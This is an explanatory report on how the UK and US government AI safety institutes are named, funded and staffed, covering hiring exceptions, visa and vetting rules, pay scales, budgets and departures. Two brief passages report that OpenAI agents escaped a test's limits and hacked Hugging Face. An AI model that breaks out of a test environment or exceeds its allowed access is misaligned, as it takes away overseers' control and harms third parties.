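# Staffing of Government AI Safety Institutes

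## What the institutes are and where their staff could come from

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, studies the risks they pose and advises ministers about them. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Other governments followed. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders agreed to link the institutes in a network that also included Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the European Union.

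Little of this work existed as a government job before 2023. It needs people who can draw out a model's capabilities, people who can recognise a dangerous answer about a pathogen, and people who can turn the results into advice a minister can use. The first group worked mostly at AI companies, universities and a handful of nonprofits devoted to AI risk, while the last worked in the civil service. An institute therefore has to hire from several kinds of employer, and people outside the institutes have argued about the mix almost from the beginning.

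### What an institute does

The core of the job is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers may give a model a series of hacking exercises and count how many it completes. Or they may give two groups of people a biology problem, let only one group use the model, and measure the difference in performance, called uplift.

The institutes evaluate some models before release, with the developer's help, as the British and American institutes jointly did with a model in 2024. They evaluate others after release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, so the US institute could assess it without the company's permission.

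The US institute has published the fullest description of its functions, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The institute is industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also examines rival countries' AI systems for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and represents American interests abroad against regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

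Standards are the less visible half of the American institute's remit. It helps companies write voluntary standards and publishes guidance on how to run tests. NIST lists a document on the statistics of evaluating language models, a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027, and an agreement to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI tools.

The UK institute leans further towards research. Its staff investigate risks and develop and test mitigations, the technical measures that might reduce those risks. At times a single person has been the institute's link to ministers. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI.

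Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model. The US institute works through voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In August the White House settled a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

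British practice also rests on voluntary company commitments. In a letter to the AI minister on 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, asked whether these were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She wrote after several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The European Union is the main exception in the network. Its AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, although the code of practice that helps them comply is optional.

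Hiring matters more for an institute that cannot compel companies to give it access. It needs staff whom companies trust with unreleased models and who know enough to notice when the access offered is narrow or convenient for the company. The people who best fit this description often used to work for the companies.

### Names and home departments

Both institutes have changed their names twice, so the simplest labels for them are "the UK institute" and "the US institute". The UK institute has also changed departments.

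| Date | UK institute | Home |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| 2 November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Same department |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | Same department |
| July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |

| Date | US institute | Home |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
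| 3 June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Same agency |
| By 8 November 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Same agency |

The British move came after Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The breakup was announced on 21 July (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). The Record reported that cyber policy and digital services went to the culture department, science to the business department, and AI policy and the institute to the Cabinet Office. That split put AI security and cyber policy in different departments for the first time.

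The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of Whitehall. Some descriptions give its parent body as the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The two labels are compatible because, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the new office combines No. 10 with the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the Prime Minister. The office also contains a new AI Taskforce, which drives the government's overall AI strategy and is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, out of which the institute grew.

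The US institute has stayed within the Department of Commerce, but its name has changed with the politics. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a post by the advocacy group ARI, dates Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement of the first change to 3 June 2025. A week later, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the renamed centre would continue to operate within the agency.

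The second change came after Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September 2026. The order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). It is unclear exactly when the institute took its new name, but the Associated Press was using it by 8 November.

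In the same Associated Press article, which ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former government officials said anonymously that the White House had recently begun informally overseeing the institute as well, and that one of its offices had asked the institute's officials to report to it. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. If their account is right, the US institute is formally part of Commerce but also answers in part to the President's staff. The UK institute has also moved closer to the centre of government, but openly, through a published reorganisation.

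### Four sources of staff

The institutes' staff come from four main places. The most discussed is the AI safety community, a network of nonprofits, researchers and funders that formed out of concern that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many of its members have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good and that has funded much of the field's research. One typical organisation in the community, the Center for AI Safety, is a San Francisco nonprofit founded in 2022 that does technical research, campaigns for safer AI and supports people entering the field.

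Career officials are permanent government employees who are not political appointees. They include policy civil servants who draft briefings, as well as staff of intelligence agencies and of standards agencies such as NIST. The British project involved them from the start. In his first progress report, Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the Taskforce, announced an advisory board drawn from both AI research and national security. The page for that report, Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, also lists the recruitment of expert AI researchers and partnerships with technical organisations, so the plan combined government and technical expertise before the institute had its present form.

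Academics are people whose main post is at a university. Institutes need machine learning researchers, as well as biologists and chemists to test models for dangerous knowledge and psychologists to test how models influence people. Industry staff come from companies, especially frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. This group also includes engineers from other software firms and investors like Hogarth.

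People move between these groups, and Leung could be counted in any of the four, depending on the year. She earned a doctorate at Oxford and helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI there, a research group with firm roots in the AI safety community. She then led work on governance at OpenAI before joining the British government, where by September 2026 she was one of the most senior advisers on AI. That month the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up her two full-time posts, become the institute's vice-chair, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

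This report counts each person once, under their last main employer before the institute, and names any other important ties alongside. Leung therefore counts as a recruit from industry. Her Stanford fellowship doesn't affect the count because it came after she joined the government.

Counting staff by employer will tend to understate the AI safety community's presence and overstate that of industry and academia. The other three sources are kinds of employer, whereas the community is also a matter of shared concerns, friendships and funding, so these ties need naming too. A researcher at a frontier lab or a university can belong to it fully without ever having worked for one of its nonprofits. But counting every scientist who worries about AI risk as a member would overstate the community's presence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a short statement on the risk of human extinction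 from AI, and hundreds of AI professors signed it, along with the leaders of major AI companies. Signing it did not make someone a member of the community.

### Why the mix is contentious

Critics of the AI safety community say it is insular. They argue that its members work for one another's organisations, depend on the same few funders and learn the subject from the same writings, and so come to share assumptions that nobody outside has properly tested. Two of these are that the gravest danger from AI is a catastrophe caused by future systems, and that tests for dangerous capabilities are a good way to foresee it. On this view, a public body that hired mainly from the community would inherit these assumptions. It would spend public money on the risks the community already cared about and neglect harms the community thinks minor, such as biased decisions in welfare or policing. Its own research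 might never expose the mistake, since the same people would choose the questions and judge the answers.

Much of this is hard to test from the outside. Shared employers and funders are documented, but close ties do not make a belief wrong. The 2023 statement shows that worry about extreme risks was not confined to the community, although signing takes little effort and company leaders have their own reasons to describe their products as powerful. For years, one of the community's more speculative-sounding fears was that an AI system might escape its developers' control, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. That makes one of the shared assumptions look less like a belief only the community would hold, but it does not settle how an institute should divide its money between extreme risks and everyday ones.

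In 2023, few people had tested models for dangerous capabilities, and many of those who had were part of the community. Excluding them would have made an institute more independent of the community's views but less able to check those views.

Recruits from elsewhere raise the opposite worry, that they bring loyalties of their own. An engineer from a frontier lab may still have friends there, own its shares or hope to return, and may then have to report that the lab's new model is unsafe. The institute already has one reason to be gentle with the lab, because it relies on the lab's goodwill for access. Onwurah raised the issue of conflicting loyalties in the case of the chairman of ARIA, a British research-funding agency, who was taking a senior post at Anthropic while keeping his public one. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts are too large for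 an official to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions. ARIA is not the institute, and holding both jobs at once is a more serious conflict than having left one for the other, but her question also applies to anyone who evaluates a former employer's model.

Officials have loyalties too, chiefly to the government of the day. A minister who is courting AI investment may not welcome a damaging evaluation, and a civil servant's promotion can depend on ministers and their senior staff. Critics of the US institute's reported link to the White House told the Associated Press that its findings might be altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Staff from intelligence agencies pose a different problem. They are trained to keep secrets, but outside scientists can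 check an evaluation only if it is published.

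## Hiring rules, pay and budgets: who can join and who stays

Neither Britain nor the United States designed its civil service to compete for AI engineers. Their ordinary hiring procedures exist to stop ministers and managers from giving public jobs to their friends. These procedures are slow, tie pay to grade and mostly favour a country's own citizens. Both countries also allow other lawful hiring routes, and the route an institute uses is closely related to which of the four sources its staff come from.

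### How the UK institute hires

By default, the British civil service hires through fair and open competition: a department advertises a job and appoints the best candidate on merit. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces the rule. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment when the needs of the civil service justify it, or when the job belongs to a government employment scheme. The Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten categories. Exception 1, for temporary appointments, matters most for the institute. Others cover secondments (loans of staff from another employer) and highly specialist skills.

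In most cases a department can apply Exception 1 itself, and the Commission audits it. But the Commission must approve in advance if the post is at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service (a director's grade) or higher, or if it pays as much as Pay Band 2 does. The salary condition applies to some of the institute's hires because it pays some software engineers as much as a director. When the institute advertised for its own director in June 2026, the salary range started at £100,000. An engineer on its technical scale passes that figure at Level 5, the middle level. Without a special arrangement, the department would have had to seek the Commission's approval for each such hire separately, while the candidate considered other offers.

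The institute brought this problem to the Commission in 2024, and they piloted Class Approvals. Under a Class Approval, the Commission agrees to a type of post and the conditions for filling it, and the department can then make several appointments without seeking separate approval for each. The business case was that the team had an urgent goal and needed skills that the rest of government could not supply. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) adds that candidates in this field expect to start work about a week after applying.

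Under the safeguards, candidates go through several technical and behavioural interviews, and posts must fit the agreed description. The institute also regularly reports its appointments to the Commission, which publishes those at Pay Band 2 and above. As its confidence grew, the Commission raised the number of exceptions the department could make, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

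These conditions test whether a person can do the job, but they do much less to widen the field of candidates, the part of fair and open competition that would address the charge of insularity. A manager who can appoint without a full competition can more easily choose someone they already know, and there were still few experienced testers in 2024. The Commission was praising its own pilot and gave no figures for applicants per post or candidates turned down.

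An excepted post could still be advertised openly. In August 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's parent, advertised for an engineer to work on user interfaces. The advert, *UX Engineer* (2024), was labelled "Temporary (not fair and open)". Outsiders could apply, but the department did not have to run the competition under the full rules.

Published lists show that the institute has relied heavily on the arrangement. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), which covers April to September 2025, has 33 entries, and 15 of them are the institute's. Six of the 15 have a notification date of 24 October, after the period had ended. All 15 are temporary appointments of 24 months, and nearly all are technical, including software and research engineers, a data scientist, and a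 head of alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). The other 18 entries are all secondments, 12 of them lawyers on loan to the competition regulator. The institute was therefore the only public body on this list that used the arrangement to hire people rather than borrow them.

Fifteen is a minimum, because the Commission leaves out people whose names it has redacted for confidentiality and everyone paid below the threshold, including the institute's junior researchers. Earlier figures suggest that many exceptions were for lower-paid staff. DSIT counted 16 exceptions in July and August 2024, only one of them at a senior civil service grade, in its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. It said that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at the institute.

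The request came just after the general election of July 2024, when exceptions had become controversial for reasons unrelated to AI. The Civil Service Commission reviewed appointments from those two months across the civil service and was "largely satisfied", but asked departments to justify exceptions more clearly and keep better track of them. When it followed up, starting in December 2025, it found that about half of the organisations had fully done so. The Commission said in its annual report that it now also publishes a monthly list of the senior exceptions it approves.

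Technical candidates send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. Candidates for non-technical jobs also send a CV and have two to four interviews, sometimes with a presentation or a take-home task, and the institute does not insist on the set answer formats common in civil service interviews. Hiring for jobs on the ordinary civil service track can still follow a process that career officials know well. When the institute was hiring someone to lead its work on pay in July 2026, it assessed candidates against four standard behaviours, including "Delivering at Pace", and invited existing civil servants to apply on loan from their departments.

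Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, defends the special treatment of technical staff. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he argues that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make niche technical talent harder to spot. He has a point, since a researcher's published work is often the best evidence of ability and it bears the researcher's name. But hiding names also stops a panel from favouring its friends, and the institute loses some of that protection when it considers reputations.

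### Nationality and vetting

The UK institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. For other jobs it follows the normal civil service rules, which require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or something similar. An American engineer from a frontier lab can join fairly easily, while an American policy researcher from a safety nonprofit usually cannot unless they have already settled in Britain. This makes the institute's policy staff more likely to be career officials or people from the British AI safety community.

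The institute may relax the rule for one of its most senior posts. In June 2026 it offered foreign candidates for chief research officer an "alternative appointment route", subject to approval. It made no such offer in the matching advert for a director, who leads on policy, national security and operations.

Security clearance is harder to get around. The two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A foreign engineer who moves to London for a 24-month contract may not qualify for even the lower levels until the contract is ending. Not every job needs vetting, but Wallich says the process can prevent experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. In practice, this leaves the institute's classified work to career officials, especially from the intelligence agencies,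 and to British researchers.

### The American routes

American federal jobs fall mainly into the competitive service, where agencies formally rank applicants, and the excepted service, which lets agencies recruit specific people outside that system. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, criticises the competitive process as rigid and slow. It also notes that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, has authorised direct hiring for technical AI jobs until 2028, which lets agencies skip most of the ranking.

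Some paperwork remains. OPM (2026) told agencies to include four short essay questions in job adverts for most professional grades, though agencies cannot reject applicants who leave them blank. The think tank considers procedure a smaller problem now than getting suitable people to apply.

The US institute can also use people it does not employ. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff from universities, federally funded research centres and nonprofits, and the two employers can share the cost. Other agencies can lend officials, an arrangement known as a detail. *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) lists ordinary federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits as ways to work with the institute.

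These loans suit academics, career officials and the AI safety community, but they do little to bring in people from companies. Salvador and colleagues point out that the Pentagon has its own exchange programme for private-sector staff, because the Personnel Act does not cover them, and they want Congress to extend that programme to the rest of government. Until it does, an engineer at OpenAI generally has to resign to join the institute, while a professor can come for a year and then return to their university.

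Citizenship rules shrink the pool of candidates further. Since 1976 an executive order has reserved the competitive service for US citizens and nationals, with narrow exceptions. Agencies are a little freer to hire non-citizens into the excepted service, although Congress limits which ones they may pay. NIST has also long hosted foreign guest researchers. According to Salvador and colleagues, most staff at American AI developers are foreign nationals. They give no figure, but if they are even roughly right, the rule excludes a large part of the industry. Britain opens its technical posts to foreign nationals, so a Canadian or Indian researcher in San Francisco might find it easier to work for the British government than for the American one.

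The US institute has an office in downtown San Francisco as well as one in Washington, so engineers from the labs and people from the Bay Area's AI safety nonprofits don't have to move across the country to work there.

Salvador and colleagues report that people from the private sector hesitate to join because they would have to sell most of their equity in technology companies. The rule protects the public from evaluators who would profit when a lab's model passes its tests. It can be the largest single cost of the job for an early employee of a frontier lab, though it costs a researcher from a nonprofit or a university very little.

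### Pay

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff, had a maximum salary of $195,200 in 2025, at its top grade, GS-15. Agencies can add awards and bonuses, but total pay cannot exceed $250,600, the top of the separate scale for executives. Salaries for senior scientific posts and some excepted posts can exceed the GS-15 cap. The Office of Personnel Management can also let agencies exceed the overall limit for a post it deems critical, though the think tank's brief describes this as an option for AI jobs, not a current practice.

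Most British technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* page. The institute reaches those figures by adding a "technical allowance" to base pay. A Level 6 engineer gets a base of £74,605, which fits civil service norms, and an allowance of £50,395 to £60,395. The employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base, but the allowance is otherwise ordinary pay. The table converts British pay at the October 2026 exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound.

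| Post | Annual pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, Level 3 (lowest technical level) | £65,000–£75,000 | $87,000–$101,000 |
| UK institute, Level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | $141,000–$154,000 |
| UK institute, Level 7 (highest) | £145,000 | $195,000 |
| UK institute, director | £100,000–£162,500 | $134,000–$218,000 |
| UK institute, chief research officer | £230,000–£240,000 | $309,000–$322,000 |
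| US General Schedule, maximum | | $195,200 |
| US federal executives, maximum | | $250,600 |

The top of the British scale and the GS-15 cap are almost the same in dollars. The cap probably hurts more in San Francisco, where the labs pay more than they do in London. The British government has also gone well past its usual pay limits for one person. The AI Security Institute's research chief would earn at least £67,500 more than its director, although the two are equal co-leaders (*Chief Research Officer*, job advert, June 2026). The research chief's salary would also be far above the £174,000 that DSIT offered for the director general in charge of all its AI work (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*).

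Neither government pays nearly as much as the labs. Salvador and colleagues put median pay for software engineers in the industry at more than $500,000, over two and a half times the GS-15 maximum. Meta reportedly offered packages of up to $1.5 billion in 2025 to build its superintelligence team, but such offers went to a handful of people, so the median is the fairer comparison for an institute looking for good engineers.

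Pay at the London institute has also not risen. DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) advert listed £65,000 to £135,000 for Levels 3 to 6 in December 2024, and the later scale has the same bottom and top for those levels. Base salaries have risen, but allowances have fallen by the same amount, so staff gain a little pension but no extra pay. In July 2026 the institute was hiring someone, at £44,620, to work on pay and retention, which the AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* advert described as "top priorities" for its director and chief technology officer.

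An official in the middle grades earns that figure, while the most junior technical recruit starts £20,000 higher. The AI Security Institute's *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)* advert offered £81,000 to £117,800 to manage the Research Unit of about 120 people, which is less than some of the unit's engineers earn. Officials get other things in return for lower pay, such as a permanent career and a department to go back to after being on loan.

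The pay scales affect each source of recruits differently. A university researcher a few years past a doctorate would usually get a rise at Level 3 or 4. People at nonprofits may gain or lose a little. Engineers from the labs take a large pay cut, so those who join have either made their money already or want the work enough to accept less. Salvador and colleagues note that many top AI researchers choose employers for their mission anyway. The people most drawn to an AI safety institute's mission are likely to be those already worried about catastrophic risk, so low pay may strengthen the AI safety community's presence even among recruits from industry.

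People take the pay cut for reasons other than worry about AI. The UK institute offers early access to several companies' unreleased models, freedom to publish, and research without pressure to ship a product, all of which could appeal to someone sceptical of catastrophic risk. National security work also attracts people. No published figures separate these motives, so how far lower pay skews the staff towards people worried about AI is a guess.

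### How many people the budgets can buy

The best public estimate of what an American evaluator costs comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that produced it in 2026 to argue for a bigger budget. The estimate starts with the GS-15 maximum salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs, which gives about $350,000. Adding 10% for overhead brings the cost to $385,000. Contracts and grants add 10% of that sum and computing power adds 8%, for a total of about $454,000 a year per technical employee.

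Dividing a budget by that figure gives the number of staff it could support:

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill to put the institute into law | 44 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for doing every assigned task | 185 |
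| $100 million | Amendment to the House bill, since withdrawn | 220 |

These numbers are upper limits implied by a cost model, not reported headcounts. The model uses one salary for everybody, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior scientists. It is also sensitive to computing costs, which can be high for long tests on many models. If computing took 30% of the base instead of 8%, $10 million would support about 19 people. Still, Salvador and colleagues put the actual staff at 20 to 30 in March 2026, so the model seems about right.

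The ceiling applies only to people the institute pays for itself. It can add staff without using much of its budget if an agency lends an official for free or a university shares the cost of a professor. IFP mentions such loans as a stopgap while Congress decides. An institute with little money has good reason to rely on them, and therefore on the employers willing to lend, which in AI safety include nonprofits with their own donors. IFP also wants Congress to pass the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships at NIST. An institute with more money could choose its staff with less regard to who else was paying.

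Funding for the American institute has not kept pace with the ambitions for it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reported in July that the institute's $10 million for 2026 was the same as in each of the previous two years. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, believes it needs closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the institute would need. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported the amendment. Salvador and colleagues, who are conservatives close to the administration, ask for $50 million to $100 million.

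Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources". He wanted it to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", a phrase that fits a model in which engineers serve for a year or two and then return to industry. The US Tech Force, a federal programme of one- and two-year technical fellowships that OPM announced in December 2025, works in much the same way. It drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, which suggests that many technical people would consider temporary government work, though expressing interest does not commit them to leaving a $500,000 job.

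Britain has spent far more than the United States on its institute. ABC News put the American allocation at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Under IFP's model, that would support about 176 staff, compared with the roughly 200 the institute reported in June 2026. Ahead of the October 2026 budget, the British government promised the institute another £120 million, or $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even spread over four years, the increase alone would provide four times the US institute's annual appropriation each year.

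Money on that scale lets the UK institute hire people from all four sources at once. It does not raise individual offers, because the pay scale sets those. The Chief Secretary to the Treasury also has to approve the most senior salaries under the UK government's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025). Extra money could go into more posts, computing or grants to outside researchers long before it closed the pay gap with the labs.

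### Leaving

The exception used to hire people into the UK institute also limits how long they can stay. Each of the 15 temporary appointments on the 2025 list lasts 24 months, so if they began around the time the department reported them, they will end between spring and autumn 2027. To extend a contract at that pay level, the department needs the Commission's approval again. Otherwise, staff must win a permanent post to stay. A two-year contract also makes loyalty to a lab a more pressing question, because staff will soon need another job.

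Fixed terms matter less to people who have a job to return to. Professors can go back to their universities, and officials on loan can go back to their departments. Researchers from small nonprofits and engineers who resigned from a company have to find new jobs. Wallich says rigid promotion rules frustrate permanent staff.

Several of the institute's most senior figures have left in the last two years. Its careers page carries endorsements from Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, listed as its former chief scientist and former research director. Leung, a third technical leader, has moved to vice-chair and no longer works there full-time. Officials tend to move within government instead. Oliver Ilott, a former director of the institute, became the department's acting director general for AI in August 2025.

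Wallich himself moved from the institute to the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety nonprofit, where he manages a fellowship that prepares people for jobs in the field. Moves like this can be useful, since someone who knows how government works can train others to work in it. They also mean that the institute and the AI safety community exchange staff.

In the United States, the first wave of departures began in February 2025, when the new administration set out to dismiss probationary employees across the government. These are people recently hired or promoted, who have weaker protection against dismissal. News reports put the planned cuts at NIST at almost 500 people, but the agency eventually dismissed several dozen. The plan particularly threatened the institute because it was only about a year old, so most of its recruits from industry, academia and the AI safety community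 were still on probation. Long-serving NIST scientists who had transferred to it were much safer.

Those officials have since lost some job security too. In June 2026 Trump converted about 8,000 career posts in "policy-related" work to at-will employment, including jobs in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments, as reported in Defense One's *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds* (2026). Job security is one of the few things the government can offer that a lab cannot, and an engineer considering a large pay cut to work there would now get less of it in return.

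More staff left the US institute in 2026, and by November it had no permanent director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited six months earlier to help manage the institute. Losing three senior people would be serious for a team of a few dozen, even if they continued to direct its work from the White House.

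The best-known move from an institute to a frontier lab was by Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, who left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic to lead its work on beneficial uses of AI. Her new job was not in model testing, but Anthropic had been one of the first companies to sign a testing agreement with the institute, in 2024, while she was running it. US law permanently bars former officials from lobbying the government for someone else on specific matters they handled personally, such as a particular contract. It does not stop them from joining a company they used to deal with.

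The UK's business appointment rules require many departing officials to get permission before they take an outside job. The department can impose a waiting period or other conditions. When David Knott, the Government Chief Technology Officer, left at the end of 2025 for consulting and other roles, DSIT's conditions took effect while he was still in post. The rules apply to staff below the senior grades mainly when they have dealt with the new employer or seen its competitors' secrets. Both are probably true of anyone who has tested unreleased models from several labs.

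The rules apply to more staff than the published decisions cover. DSIT publishes its decisions only for former staff at the two lowest levels of the senior civil service and their equivalents. If an engineer on £90,000 went from testing a lab's models to working for that lab, the department might well attach conditions to the move, but the public would probably never see them.

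## Who the UK institute hired

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed about 1,500 civil servants, and only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. Rajkumar had three years of experience in the field and had paused his PhD that April to join the department. Hogarth credited him with shaping much of the government's early spending on AI safety. Three years later the institute had about 200 staff. Its research leaders came mostly from universities and AI companies, its directors came from government, and Hogarth, a technology investor, was still chair.

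### Headcount

The institute publishes staff numbers irregularly and counts different groups at different times.

| Date | Number | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers in the whole department |
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | Technical researchers |
| June 2026 | More than 100 | Technical staff |
| June 2026 | About 200 | All staff |

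Hogarth (2024) gave the first count of the whole research team in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report. He wanted 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of that year. The institute had more than 30 by May, according to its *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024), so it had to hire somewhat faster for the rest of the year to reach the target. It is unclear whether it did. At the end of 2025, Beaumont (2025), the director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the team of researchers, engineers, policy specialists and operators had grown, but he gave no numbers.

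Staff figures for 2026 differ, probably because The New York Times counted only technical staff. Its *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute at roughly 100 employees in May, and a month later the institute gave a total of about twice that. The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives "100+" for technical staff alone. In October the institute's home page still gave "over 100", which is only a minimum.

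The institute's Research Unit has about 120 people, which leaves around 80 in policy, strategy, operations and leadership. This is the best available estimate of the non-research staff, but it is rough because it subtracts one rounded number from another. The institute recruits these staff from No. 10, the national security community, start-ups and large companies. They get far less attention than the researchers, although they may make up two-fifths of the organisation.

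### What "years of experience" measures

In 2023 Hogarth published the total number of years that members of his research team had spent working on frontier AI, rather than a headcount. He later called this total the institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator. It was 3 years when he arrived in June, 50 after his first 11 weeks, 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024.

He described the jump from 3 to 50 as an order-of-magnitude increase in the state's capacity. The arithmetic is correct, but the starting point was a single doctoral student, so almost any team would have produced a similar jump. In February 2024, 23 researchers had 168 years between them, an average of 7.3 each. If the average was about the same in 2023, the team had roughly seven people in September and about 20 in October. The real numbers could differ a good deal, because each senior recruit changes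 a small team's average.

A cumulative total also treats one person with ten years of experience as equal to five people with two years each, even though five people can run more tests. Hogarth didn't explain what counted as frontier AI experience, so a doctorate might count in full or not at all, as might the years of a professor who worked for the institute part-time. The total also doesn't show turnover. It rose by only 18 years between October and January, while two prominent academic and nonprofit recruits were leaving.

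The measure also leaves out most of what officials and scientists from other fields know. A microbiologist who can judge whether a model's answer would help someone grow a pathogen may have no experience of frontier AI. The measure does not distinguish between kinds of AI experience either. A year at Google DeepMind and a year at a nonprofit focused on AI catastrophe risk each add one, so the total could have tripled with recruits from either, and readers could not have told which. By the fourth progress report, in May 2024, Hogarth had dropped the measure and gave only a headcount.

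### Where the first researchers came from

The closest thing to an official list of where staff had worked is one sentence that Hogarth wrote in September 2023. He reported that his team included people with experience at Microsoft, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. The last three are research organisations in the AI safety community. Redwood is a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

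Hogarth did not say how many people came from each employer, and "experience from" is loose, because one researcher may have worked at two of the five. But the team had perhaps seven people, so former staff of the three safety organisations he named were probably a substantial part of it. The safety community's share of the researchers was probably larger in those first months than at any time since, although no later list exists for comparison.

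The way the Taskforce recruited would have favoured people already worried about the risks of frontier models, because its mission of evaluating those risks appealed most to them. In October 2023 Hogarth wrote that persuading leading AI researchers to join had been his hardest challenge, because companies offered them more money, prestige and chances to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", he wrote. He also described discovering, on a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, that AI researchers had been telling their contacts to join. Exceptions to the usual civil service competition let the department appoint recruits quickly.

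Word of mouth was a sensible way to find experts in such a small field, but it also brings in people who know one another. The supporters Hogarth thanked belonged to what he called an "emerging international network of people who take this technology seriously". An engineer who knew no one in that network could still apply through the online form, but was less likely to hear from a friend that the job was worth the pay cut.

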